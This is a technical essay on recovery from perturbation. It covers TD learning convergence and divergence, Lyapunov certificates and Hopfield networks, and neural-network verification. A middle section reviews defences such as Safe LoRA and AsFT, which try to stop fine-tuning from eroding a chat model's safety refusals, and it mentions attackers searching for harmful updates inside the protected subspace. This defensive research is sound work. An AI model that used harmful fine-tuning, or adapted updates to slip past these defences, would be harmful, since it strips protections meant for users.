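The small case is a reinforcement-learning problem stated without the field's terms. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. A policy is its rule for choosing actions, and a state is a situation it can be in. The value of a state is the total reward the program can expect from there on, with rewards k steps ahead multiplied by gᵏ, where the discount g lies between 0 and 1. Here, a perturbation displaces the list of value estimates, or the weights that produce it.

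For a fixed policy, let r(s) be the expected reward on leaving state s, and P(s, s′) the probability of moving from s to s′. The Bellman operator T turns one list of estimates V into another:

(TV)(s) = r(s) + g·Σ P(s, s′)·V(s′).

The true values are the fixed point of T. If two lists V and W differ by at most δ in any entry, the averages of their next values also differ by at most δ, so TV and TW differ by at most gδ. T is therefore a contraction with factor g in the max norm. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the same for a "soft" version of T that replaces the choice of the best action with a smooth function. If a memory fault corrupts entries of the list, each application of T multiplies the largest error by at most g.

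A game like chess has too many states to store a list with one entry for each. The usual remedy is to describe each state s by a few numbers φ(s), called features, and estimate its value as a weighted sum of them. If Φ is the matrix whose rows are the features, the estimates are V = Φw, and the algorithm only needs to store the weights w. The lists of this form make up a linear subspace. Applying T to one of them usually produces a list outside the subspace, so the algorithm has to project the result back to the nearest list inside it.

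Nearest in which norm? If the data contain state s with frequency d(s), then fitting the weights by least squares measures the length of V by

‖V‖² = Σ d(s)·V(s)².

If D is the diagonal matrix of the frequencies and no feature is redundant, the projection is Π = Φ(ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀD. It is nonexpansive in the norm weighted by D.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, showed that T is a contraction in the same norm if the data come from running the policy under evaluation. In the long run such data contain each state at its steady-state frequency, which one further step of the policy does not change. For any list V, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

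Σ d(s)·(Σ P(s, s′)V(s′))² ≤ Σ d(s)·Σ P(s, s′)V(s′)² = Σ d(s′)·V(s′)².

The last equality uses the steady state. Averaging over next states therefore never increases the weighted length, and multiplying by g shrinks it. Π and T now use the same norm, so ΠT is a contraction with factor g, and by Banach's theorem it has exactly one fixed point, Φw*.

In practice a learner doesn't know T and sees one transition at a time. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, moves from s to s′, receives a reward r and updates the weights by

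w → w + α·(r + g·V(s′) − V(s))·φ(s),

where α is the learning rate. Let e = Φw − Φw* be the current error. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that the average update has a component towards w*: its dot product with w − w* is at most g‖e‖² − ‖e‖², which is negative unless e is zero. With learning rates that shrink on a suitable schedule, the weights converge to w* with probability 1 from any starting point. So a fault that corrupts the weights has no lasting effect, provided that the learning rates have not already shrunk too far to repair it in the time available.

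The weights return to w*, but Φw* is usually neither the true value list V nor even the closest approximation ΠV. Since ΠV = ΠTV, the distance from Φw* to V is at most g times that same distance plus ‖ΠV − V‖. It follows that

‖Φw* − V‖ ≤ ‖ΠV − V‖ / (1 − g).

With g = 0.9, the learned values may be up to ten times as far from the truth as the best available approximation. *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's shorter account of the same work, gives a bound for a family of methods with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. This parameter sets how much weight the target puts on rewards further ahead. The multiplier becomes (1 − λg)/(1 − g), which is 1.9 for λ = g = 0.9. If the features can represent the true values exactly, the bound is zero and the learned values return to the true ones.

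### Data from somewhere else

Often the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated, as when a hospital uses records of its old treatment policy to evaluate a new one. In this setting, called off-policy learning, the frequencies d(s) are no longer the steady state of the policy being evaluated. The projection is still nonexpansive in the norm weighted by d, but T may not be a contraction in that norm.

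The simplest failure has two states with one feature each, equal to 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. The estimates are w and 2w. The first state always leads to the second, which leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. The true values are therefore zero, and w = 0 represents them perfectly. Let g = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and suppose that the data contain only transitions out of the first state. Each update is

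w → w + 0.1·(0.9·2w − w)·1 = 1.08w.

With w = 1, the first state's estimate is 1 and its target is 1.8. The update raises the estimate to 1.08, but the second state shares the weight, so the target rises to 1.944 and the estimate never catches up. After 100 updates, the weight is about 2,200 times its initial size. Each update multiplies the weight by 1 + 0.8α, so a smaller learning rate α slows the growth but doesn't stop it. The weight w = 0 is an unstable fixed point, since an error of 0.001 grows to 2.2 in the same 100 updates.

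An update at the second state multiplies w by 0.96. The policy visits the first state once and then stays in the second, so on its own data the weight grows by 8% once and then decays. (Strictly, the 1997 theorem needs a small chance of returning to the first state, so that the policy keeps visiting both.) For small learning rates, the weight diverges on average if more than a third of the updates occur at the first state, so it diverges when both states are sampled equally. Equal sampling is the case worked through above with F and P, where exact projection also gave a factor of 1.08, though the match is a coincidence.

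Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that for any mismatch between the sampling frequencies and the policy's steady-state frequencies, there is a system with those steady-state frequencies and a set of linear features for which the method diverges. This does not mean that every mismatch causes divergence, but a proof of recovery under mismatched sampling must use something about the features or the transitions.

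Leemon Baird published the best-known example in 1995. It has seven states, eight weights and zero rewards. The data-gathering policy usually jumps to one of the first six states, while the policy under evaluation always goes to the seventh. The features can represent the true values, yet the weights grow without limit, even when the algorithm averages over all transitions to remove sampling noise. *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (2023) reports that about 3,000 papers had mentioned the example by August 2023, many of which use it to test new algorithms. Hanna's lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison list the three ingredients that these failures share: weights common to several states, targets built from the learner's own estimates, and data from another policy. Researchers call this combination the "deadly triad".

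### Repairs

Baird's own fix was to run gradient descent on the Bellman error, the squared gap between V and TV. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) notes that this method often learns slowly and needs two independent samples of what follows each state. With a single sample, the squared gap also includes the random variation in the next state's value, so the learner would partly be minimising noise. The second sample can be obtained by replaying the state in a simulator, which isn't possible when the data are hospital records.

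Geoffrey Gordon's fix, also from 1995, was to restrict the approximator to "averagers", which estimate each value as a weighted average of stored values. Averaging never increases the largest difference between two lists of values, so an averager is nonexpansive in the max norm, the norm in which T contracts for any data. The drawback is that this seems to require storing many of the training examples. Later methods reweight the updates or use gradient descent on a projected form of the Bellman error. Lim and Lee report in *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that some of these methods converge to a biased answer, and that the gradient methods rest on an assumption about the environment that can fail for off-policy data.

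Lim and Lee's own result, from 2025, leaves the projection alone and strengthens the contraction. Instead of using an estimate after one step, the learner adds up n steps of reward under the policy being evaluated and only then uses an estimate, which it discounts by gⁿ. In the max norm this n-step operator has the factor gⁿ. A projection onto a linear subspace can stretch the max norm only by some finite factor, which they write ‖Π‖. The combination is a contraction as soon as

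gⁿ·‖Π‖ < 1,

and a large enough n always achieves this. For features 1 and 2 with equal sampling, ‖Π‖ is 1.2. One step gives 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and two steps give 0.81 × 1.2 = 0.972, so n = 2 is enough. Lim and Lee's own two-state example has features 1 and 3 and g = 0.99. The stretch is again 1.2, but the weaker discount means that n has to be at least 19.

The theorem assumes that the data include every state, so it doesn't cover the version that updates only the first state. For that version, the factor is 0.9 + 0.2gⁿ, which drops below 1 at n = 7.

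A value of n that barely satisfies the condition is a poor choice because it gives a large error bound. Lim and Lee bound the final error by ‖ΠV − V‖/(1 − gⁿ‖Π‖), now in the max norm. For g = 0.9 and ‖Π‖ = 1.2, the multiplier on ‖ΠV − V‖ is about 36 at n = 2 and 1.7 at n = 10. But with a larger n, the sums of rewards are longer and vary more from sample to sample, and off-policy data need a larger correction for the actions that the target policy would have chosen.

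No comparable theorem exists for deep networks. The functions that a network of fixed size can represent do not generally form a convex set, so a target function may have more than one nearest match in the set, and projecting two functions onto it may move them further apart. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear approximator that diverges even on the policy's own data, but they called it contrived and left open whether neural networks could diverge in the same way. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, still reports no global convergence guarantees outside problems whose values fit in a table, and warns that small implementation choices can decide whether an algorithm converges.

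Many deep systems compute their targets from an older, frozen copy of the network, which steadies training in practice. In the two-state example, freezing the target makes the problem worse. Fitting the first state fully to a frozen target multiplies w by 1.8, and this repeats with each new frozen copy. Kang also concludes that frozen targets do not solve the problem.

### Projecting the weights of a language model

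Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning on a customer's data can weaken those refusals even if the data are harmless. Several methods try to prevent this by restricting weight changes to directions that are supposed to preserve safety.

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu et al., 2024) applies a projection once, after fine-tuning. The method builds on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix and trains a small correction ΔW to add to it. For each layer, V is the safety-trained chat model's weights minus the base model's weights. The matrix V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects ΔW onto the subspace that V spans. Safe LoRA does this only in layers where ΔW and its projection point in sufficiently different directions, because projecting more layers removes more of what the model has learned.

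If V is square and has full rank, the exact formula gives the identity matrix, which leaves updates unchanged. Safe LoRA's default version instead uses VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries, because this is about 250 times faster to compute. That matrix is not a projection. If V stretches two perpendicular directions by 0.3 and 0.4, the matrix multiplies updates in those directions by 0.18 and 0.32. If the stretches are 3 and 4, it multiplies them by 1.8 and 3.2. The proof of nonexpansiveness does not apply to it, so the case for Safe LoRA has to rest on experiments.

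Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. This raised its harmfulness score, which GPT-4 assigned on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.058 to 4.66. Safe LoRA lowered the score to 1.055 and restored the model's general ability. But undoing the fine-tuning completely would have produced nearly the same figures, and this data set taught the model nothing worth keeping. A second experiment is more informative because it mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries. Fine-tuning on this mixture raised the model's summary score from 34% to 50.7%. Safe LoRA altered about 11% of the layers, which reduced harmfulness from 2.63 to 1.30 and the summary score only to 49.8%.

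Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, act during training instead. They split each update into a part along the difference between the aligned and unaligned models and a part perpendicular to it, and add the squared length of the perpendicular part, times a constant λ, to the training loss. This is a penalty and not a projection. If the task pulls the weights in a perpendicular direction with force b, the update settles where the two balance, at b/(2λ), which is never zero. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news articles, with varying shares of harmful examples in the data, and measured the percentage of unsafe answers to new malicious requests:

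| Harmful share of the data | No defence | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 16.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 17.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| 15% | 24.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 46.8 | 20.0 | 6.0 |

Average accuracy on the news task was 83.8% with AsFT, 81.0% with Safe LoRA and 83.3% with no defence. AsFT gave weaker protection on a set of school mathematics problems, where it reduced unsafe answers from 56% to 14.4%.

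Yang and colleagues explain these results by a "narrow safety basin", a region of weight space that is long in the alignment direction and thin in harmful ones. Part of their evidence is that harmful updates are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine of about 0.0006. But in a space with so many dimensions, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given one. Their random directions have a cosine of about 0.0085, so more than 99.99% of their squared length is also perpendicular to the alignment direction. The penalty therefore restrains almost every kind of update, and this general restraint may account for some of the gain in safety. They did show that penalising movement along the alignment direction brings no such gain, but a penalty built around a random direction would be a more informative comparison.

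Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, used random controls of this sort on five Llama and Qwen models. They took the main directions of the difference between base and aligned weights, and kept only the part of a later update that lay in them. Harmful updates were more harmful, and mathematics training more effective, than when they kept the part in random directions. When they removed the same directions from an update trained on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, harmfulness fell no faster than with random directions, and mathematical accuracy fell faster. Any change in these directions seems to have a large effect.

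Some results suggest the opposite. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a correction with only 20 dimensions restores a model's safety after harmful fine-tuning. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that safety training through LoRA changes the weights in directions nearly perpendicular to the model's main ones, while full fine-tuning does not. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a few directions may be enough to restore refusals, and some training methods may keep them separate, even if not every update inside an estimated subspace is safe. The difference between a base model and a chat model also includes everything chat training taught besides safety.

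An outside test of Safe LoRA gave mixed results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on four tasks with checkable answers. With Llama-8B on school mathematics, the most accurate Safe LoRA version cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lost less than a percentage point of accuracy, but the safest version lost almost 19 points. With Qwen-8B on science questions, even the safest version gave more harmful answers than plain LoRA (6.6% against 5.7%) and was about 10 points less accurate. The researchers also warn that the automatic judge labelled many incoherent one-letter replies as unsafe, which distorts the figures for multiple-choice tasks.

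Even a perfectly computed projection would not guarantee that the model returns to the desired set, because the subspace is a different set. A subspace that contains a direction contains every multiple of it, including changes large enough to ruin the model. The subspace is also computed from two sets of weights that a developer happened to release, whereas the desired set is defined by behaviour. Projecting an update once does not make the system recover, either. It removes one component of the perturbation and leaves the other permanently in place, and nothing in the model's own operation corrects a later change. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method might adapt to it, for instance by looking for a harmful update inside the subspace.

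A more recent design aims for a narrower guarantee that can be proved. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) records the inputs X that a layer receives when the model processes a collection of harmful prompts, and projects each update so that ΔW·X = 0. Then (W + ΔW)·X = W·X, so the layer's outputs on those prompts stay the same as long as changes elsewhere in the model do not alter X. For a harmful prompt outside the collection, the layer's input may have a component outside the span of X, and the equation does not limit how the update changes the output for that component.

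## Certifying a basin of attraction

Many systems recover from small disturbances but not from large ones, so no proof of recovery can cover all of their states. An engineer has to identify a region from which the system is certain to recover. The standard method dates from 1892, when the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove stability without solving a system's equations. It relies on a single number that falls as the system runs, as a pendulum's energy does when friction slows it.

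### Lyapunov functions

Let F be a continuous rule with a fixed point p. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state. It is continuous, equals zero at p, is positive everywhere else, and satisfies

V(F(x)) < V(x)

for every x other than p in some region. The states with V(x) ≤ c form a sublevel set of V. If a sublevel set is bounded, and V falls at every state in it except p, then the whole set lies inside the basin of p.

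To prove this, take any starting state in the set. The next state has a lower V, so it is in the set too, and the same holds at every later step. The values of V keep falling but never drop below zero, so they approach some limit L. Suppose L were positive. The states would then all lie in the part of the set where V is at least L. That part is closed and bounded and doesn't contain p, so the drop V(x) − V(F(x)) has a smallest value m on it, and m is positive. After more than c/m steps V would be negative, which is impossible. So L is zero, and since p is the only state with V = 0, the states converge to p. The set has to be bounded because otherwise V could keep falling while the state went to infinity.

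The rule x → 0.5x + 0.5x³ has three fixed points, −1, 0 and 1. Let V(x) = x². The rule multiplies x by (1 + x²)/2, so it multiplies V by

((1 + x²)/2)²,

which is below 1 exactly when x lies between −1 and 1. For any r below 1, the interval from −r to r is a sublevel set on which V falls everywhere except at 0, so every start strictly between −1 and 1 returns to 0. From 0.9 the state runs through 0.81, 0.68, 0.49, 0.31 and 0.17. From 1.1 it runs through 1.22, 1.51, 2.46 and 8.67 and never comes back. A state at 1 or −1 stays where it is, so the basin of 0 is exactly the open interval from −1 to 1.

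A contraction proof in ordinary distance would cover much less than a Lyapunov proof, which only requires comparing each state with the target. The slope of the rule is 0.5 + 1.5x², which reaches 1 when x is about 0.58. Beyond that, neighbouring states move apart even while both return to 0.

The same calculation gives a rate of recovery and a tolerance for further pushes. Between −0.9 and 0.9, each step multiplies the distance from 0 by at most 0.905. A push of up to 0.0855 at every step therefore cannot move the state out of that interval, because 0.9 × 0.905 + 0.0855 = 0.9. A constant push of 0.2 is too large for any interval, and even a state that starts at 0 eventually passes 1 and keeps growing.

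The certified set has to be a sublevel set of V, not just any region where V falls. Suppose a rule acts as x → −0.9x between −0.5 and 2, and pushes any state below −0.5 further down. V = x² falls throughout that range, but a state at 1 moves to −0.9, where V is lower, and then runs away. The largest sublevel set that fits in the range is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, so V certifies only that interval.

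When a state changes continuously at a rate f(x), the condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0, so V decreases along the direction of motion. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) defines the best certificate a given V can provide as the sublevel set with the largest c for which this inequality holds everywhere in the set except at the target. A poor choice of V can make that set much smaller than the basin.

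In the 1960s Vladimir Zubov's work became available in English, with an equation whose solution avoids this loss:

∇W(x)·f(x) = −Ψ(x)·(1 − W(x)),

where Ψ is any suitable function that is positive away from the target. The solution W is zero at the target and rises to 1 exactly at the edge of the basin. If x changes at the rate −0.5x + 0.5x³, then W = x² solves the equation with Ψ = x², and it reaches 1 at −1 and 1. For most systems nobody can write down the solution, but a neural network can approximate it.

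### Hopfield networks

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and completes damaged copies of them. Each of its n units has the value +1 or −1. The connection weight w(i, j) between units i and j is the number of stored patterns in which they agree minus the number in which they differ. During recall the units update one at a time. Unit i takes the sign of its input h(i) = Σ w(i, j)·s(j), where s(j) is the current value of unit j.

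Hopfield's energy function is

E = −½ Σ w(i, j)·s(i)·s(j),

summed over all pairs of different units. The terms that involve unit i add up to −s(i)·h(i), so when the unit flips to match its input, the energy falls by 2|h(i)|. The network has finitely many states, so the energy cannot fall forever, and the network settles into a fixed point. The proof needs symmetric weights and one update at a time. Two units joined by a weight of 1 that start at +1 and −1 and update simultaneously will swap values forever.

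A falling energy shows that the network eventually stops, but not in which state. If five units store one pattern, the energy is −10 both at the pattern and at its negative. The network returns to the pattern from a start with two wrong units, but goes to the negative from one with three.

How many patterns can such a network hold and still repair them? Robert McEliece and colleagues answered this for randomly chosen patterns in *The Capacity of the Hopfield Associative Memory* (1987). If a fraction ρ of the bits is wrong, one simultaneous update of all units will very probably restore a given pattern as long as the number of patterns stays below about

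(1 − 2ρ)²·n / (2 ln n).

For 1,000 units and 10% corrupted bits, the limit is 46 patterns, or 23 if every stored pattern must be recoverable. When the network may take several updates, the factor (1 − 2ρ)² disappears, and the limits rise to 72 and 36.

The formula comes from comparing a signal with noise. With 100 of 1,000 bits wrong, the stored pattern pushes each unit towards its correct value with a strength of 900 − 100 = 800. The other 45 patterns add random pushes with a standard deviation of about 212. A unit goes wrong only if the noise exceeds 3.8 standard deviations. The expected number of wrong units is about 0.08 out of 1,000, so the pattern returns intact in one update about nine times in ten. With 100 patterns, the standard deviation of the noise rises to 315, and about half the stored patterns are no longer exact fixed points even without corruption.

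These statements apply to random errors. An attacker can choose to flip the 100 bits that most support one particular unit, making that unit take the wrong value at the next update.

### Training a controller and its certificate

Hopfield's energy function can be written down directly from the network's weights. There is no such formula for a robot with a neural controller, so engineers train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function V, then try to prove that it meets the Lyapunov conditions.

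The procedure starts from a model of the machine. If the equations are unknown, an engineer can fit them to data, as in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026). Hu, Liu and Wang assume that the true equations combine terms from a known list, such as x, x² and sin x, and estimate the coefficients. Every later proof depends on that list being complete.

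Some of the conditions on V can be built into its formula. If V is a network's output minus its output at the target, V is zero at the target whatever the weights. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) also guarantees that V is positive everywhere else. With the target at x = 0, it uses V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network built so that the distance between any two outputs is between μ and ν times the distance between the inputs. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, V always lies between 0.125‖x‖² and 2‖x‖², so a sublevel set extends at most four times as far from the target in one direction as in another.

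When the machine is at the target, the controller must give exactly the input that holds it at rest. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested another group's released controllers in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* and found that none met this condition. One controller, for a mass pushed along a line, applied an input of 0.37 at the target, where the correct input is zero. The target was therefore not a fixed point, so a proof that the mass returns to it could not be valid.

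Training both networks from random weights often fails, because an untrained controller makes the machine unstable and leaves V with nothing to learn. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the controller to imitate a standard linear one, then train V for that controller, and finally train both together. The loss at a sampled state is

max(0, V(F(x)) − V(x) + δ),

which is zero once V falls by at least δ there. Li and colleagues instead train V towards a solution of Zubov's equation, and periodically enlarge the training region to include every state that a successful trajectory passes through. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos train V for a system whose dynamics are already fixed. Their loss counts the points of a grid that belong to the largest valid sublevel set, so training enlarges the certificate directly.

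A low loss on sampled states is weak evidence about the states in between, so the next step is to search for counterexamples, states where V fails to fall. A program starts from many random states and moves each one in the direction that most increases V(F(x)) − V(x), keeping it inside the region. Any counterexample goes into the training data, and training resumes. When the search finds none, the networks are ready for a proof attempt.

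### Proving that V falls everywhere

Verification tools divide the states into boxes and compute a bound that holds for every state in a box. An example is V = x² under the rule x → 0.5x + 0.5x³, on the box from 0.4 to 0.8. There, V(x) is at least 0.16 and V(F(x)) is at most 0.43, so V changes by at most 0.27. Because this bound is positive, it doesn't prove that V falls. If the tool cuts the box in half, the bounds for both halves are still positive, though the left one is only 0.006. If it cuts each half again, the bounds for the four quarters are about −0.06, −0.08, −0.09 and −0.06. These are all negative, which proves that V falls at every state from 0.4 to 0.8.

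For neural networks there are three common ways to get the bounds.

- Bound propagation carries upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer. The tool α,β-CROWN does this with linear functions of the input, which give tighter limits than plain intervals, and splits boxes or neurons where the limits are too loose.
- Mixed-integer programming applies to networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. It gives each unit a variable that records whether it is on or off, and finds the worst case with an optimiser.
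- SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers search for a state at which the condition fails. The solver dReal uses interval arithmetic and stops splitting at a set width. If it reports that no violation exists, the condition holds, but a reported violation may be a false alarm.

Splitting takes far more computation as the number of state variables grows. Cutting each axis into 10 parts gives 100 boxes for two variables, a million for six and a trillion for twelve.

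Bounding the change in V box by box also fails near the target, however small the boxes are. In a box from 0 to b, V(x) can be as low as 0 while the upper bound on V(F(x)) is positive, so the upper bound on the change is never negative. In the one-dimensional example, dividing by x² solves this problem and shows that V shrinks by at least a factor of 0.26 whenever |x| is below 0.1. Neural certificates need a separate argument there.

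Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from verification. Such a verification can support a guarantee that the state gets close to the target and stays close, but not that it converges. Li and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind using two levels, c₁ and c₂. If V falls wherever it lies between c₁ and c₂, and no trajectory that starts with V at most c₂ can leave the verified box, then every such trajectory reaches the set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. This inner set took up less than 0.1% of the region's volume in the systems for which they reported it.

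Hu and colleagues handle the neighbourhood of the target by approximating the system there with a linear one, for which a quadratic Lyapunov function is easy to compute. The approximation is good enough within a radius that depends on how strongly the true dynamics curve. They use the largest curvature found at densely sampled states, but the true maximum may be higher. The final claim of convergence is therefore an estimate, even though the solver's result outside the neighbourhood is rigorous.

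Once V is known to fall throughout a verified box X, the next step is to find the largest sublevel set inside it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli take a larger box that contains every state reachable from X in one step, and compute the lowest value c* that V takes in the part outside X. For any c below c*, a state in X with V below c moves in one step to a state where V is lower still. The new state cannot be in the outer part, where V is at least c*, so it stays in X and in the same set. For the earlier rule on the region from −0.5 to 2, this calculation gives c* = 0.25, and so the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. Ledesma Martin and Pauli then try to verify successive rings around X, and recompute the set for the largest box that passes, without retraining.

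### Certified regions in practice

Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested the method on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor at its base has to balance upright. The state consists of the rod's angle and angular speed. The controller has 177 parameters and V has 342. Over five runs, the certified area averaged 132 inside the training region and 821 after expansion (in radians times radians per second). Each run, including training, took about four minutes on a desktop computer. The motor could exert about eight times the torque of gravity, which makes the task fairly easy.

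A quadratic V reached an average area of 324 on the pendulum. On the other task, steering a vehicle along a circular path, the quadratic V certified an area of 56 after expansion and the neural V only 24, so a neural certificate doesn't always cover more, even though it is more flexible.

Li and colleagues went to higher dimensions with continuous-time models:

| System | State variables | Average volume of the region | Strongest check of return | Time for the proof |
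|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a weak motor | 2 | 1,169 | Proof | 3.9 seconds |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 306 | Proof | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 6.6 million | Counterexample search | – |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 1.2 billion | Sampled trajectories | – |

On the pendulum, dReal needed about 28 minutes for the same proof, and on the cart it returned no answer. The volumes in different rows have different units, so they cannot be compared. The same improvement along each axis also produces a larger volume ratio in higher dimensions. The cart's region has about 330 times the volume of the best earlier one, which is a factor of about 4.3 along each axis.

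For the six-variable quadrotor, the tool took 58 hours to prove that a trajectory starting in the set V ≤ 0.2 never leaves it. This proof bounds how far the quadrotor can stray but doesn't show that it returns to hovering. For the twelve-variable quadrotor, longer searches often still found states where V rises, so V is not a valid Lyapunov function there. The evidence that this quadrotor recovers is more than a million simulated trajectories, all of which converged.

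When Li and colleagues left out the counterexample stage, every trained controller for the cart passed the trajectory test, but none passed the counterexample search. The controllers may well have been sound, since a system can return even when a particular V rises along the way. But the trajectory test did not detect that the certificates were wrong.

### Statistical certificates

A sound certificate covers every state in its region, while a statistical one infers the worst case from samples. Sampling scales much better but can miss a small region of failure. Suppose V rises only in a patch that spans a tenth of the region along each axis. In two dimensions, the patch fills 1% of the region, and a few hundred random samples will almost certainly hit it. In six dimensions, it fills a millionth of the region, and 10,000 random samples will all miss it 99% of the time.

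Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, try to improve on random sampling by running many noisy searches for states where V falls most slowly or rises. They divide the results into blocks, keep the highest rate of change in V from each, and fit these maxima with an extreme-value distribution that has a finite upper end. They accept the region if a confidence limit on that upper end is below zero.

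SCORE accepted a region for a system with 500 state variables, at a nominal confidence of 99.99%, within a 10-minute limit. The exact methods it was compared with handled at most 2 to 20 variables, depending on the method. But the test system was linear, and one can prove that a linear system is stable by solving a single matrix equation, which is quick even with 500 variables. On a nonlinear oscillator with two variables, an exact method certified 95% of the true basin and SCORE certified 83%, using the same V.

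The 99.99% figure holds only if the searches have settled into their long-run distribution and the worst state is an isolated peak. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that finite runs cannot in general confirm the first assumption, and they call the result a conditional certificate.

A probability can also appear in a sound certificate. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, study systems that random noise disturbs continually, with the noise fading to zero at the target. They prove that if V falls on average at every state of a sublevel set V < c other than the target, a state x in that set converges to the target with probability at least

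1 − V(x)/c.

If V tends to fall, it rarely reaches c from a low starting value. A system that starts with V at a tenth of c returns at least 90% of the time, but the guaranteed probability falls to zero at the edge of the set. An SMT solver can rigorously check the condition on V. The chance of up to 10% that the system doesn't return comes from its noise, whereas the 0.01% in SCORE is uncertainty about the certificate itself.

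### How large a network the tools can check

An annual competition is a good measure of what verification tools can handle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In each instance, a tool has a limited time to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample. In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write it over two months. The third tool solved 2,679.

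Two of the benchmarks concern control certificates. One of them, cersyve, has 12 networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and 2 to 6 inputs. Each network combines a certificate with the controller and the machine's dynamics. The property to verify is that a state starting in a safe set stays there. Three tools solved all 12 instances, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. These proofs establish safety, but they don't show that the system returns after a perturbation.

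The other benchmark tests whether a Lyapunov function V decreases for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Its description says "2D" because of the plane, but the state has six variables. The network has only 275 parameters, and each of the 80 instances covers a ring of states between two levels of V. A small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations to make verification easier. A proof therefore applies to this replacement, and extends to the real quadrotor only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

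The image benchmarks use much larger networks. One uses vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. The task is to prove that the predicted class stays the same when every pixel may change by up to 1/255 of its range. Another uses VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and perturbs anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Both cover robustness in a single pass through the network, with no repeated steps, so they don't test whether a system recovers.

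In the text benchmark safeNLP, a language model turns sentences into lists of numbers, and the tools verify only a classifier of about 4,000 parameters that takes 30 of those numbers as input. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, because the training method and the number of inputs that may vary also matter. The best tool solved 38 of 60 instances chosen from image classifiers that are hard to verify.

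A proof can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the tools, ranging from one case for α,β-CROWN to 955 for an early prototype with a bug in its output.

Rounding error causes a subtler problem. Properties refer to exact real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet its conditions exactly. An output that missed its conditions by up to 0.0001 still earned points but could not overturn another tool's proof. The organisers also specified which software runs the networks, which makes borderline verdicts repeatable,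 though other software may still give a different verdict.

Lyapunov certificates are especially vulnerable to rounding errors near the target, where V hardly changes. In the one-dimensional example, V drops by less than 0.00000001 at x = 0.0001. If a program uses the 32-bit arithmetic common on graphics processors and computes V as the difference between two network outputs close to 1, the rounding error can be several times larger than that drop. Some tools allow for rounding in their bounds. PyRAT, which came third, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor but not necessarily on a graphics processor. In the longer term, the competition's organisers aim to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

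## Building recovery into a robot's controller

A neural controller can perform well in simulation and still fail verification after training. Engineers can instead choose an architecture or training rule that makes the closed loop (the machine and its controller) contract. There are three main ways to do this. A recurrent equilibrium network contracts for any values of its parameters, so training can't break the guarantee. A learned contraction metric, trained alongside the controller, restricts the controller's design less. A stability filter leaves an existing controller unchanged and corrects its output only when stability is at risk, which suits learning on real hardware.

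### Contraction for every parameter value

*Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021) defines a network that updates its state x from an input u by

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + B₁w(k) + B₂u(k) + b,
w(k) = σ(Dw(k) + Cx(k) + Eu(k) + b′),

where σ is a simple nonlinear function such as tanh. The vector w appears on both sides of the second equation, so the network has to solve for it at every step.

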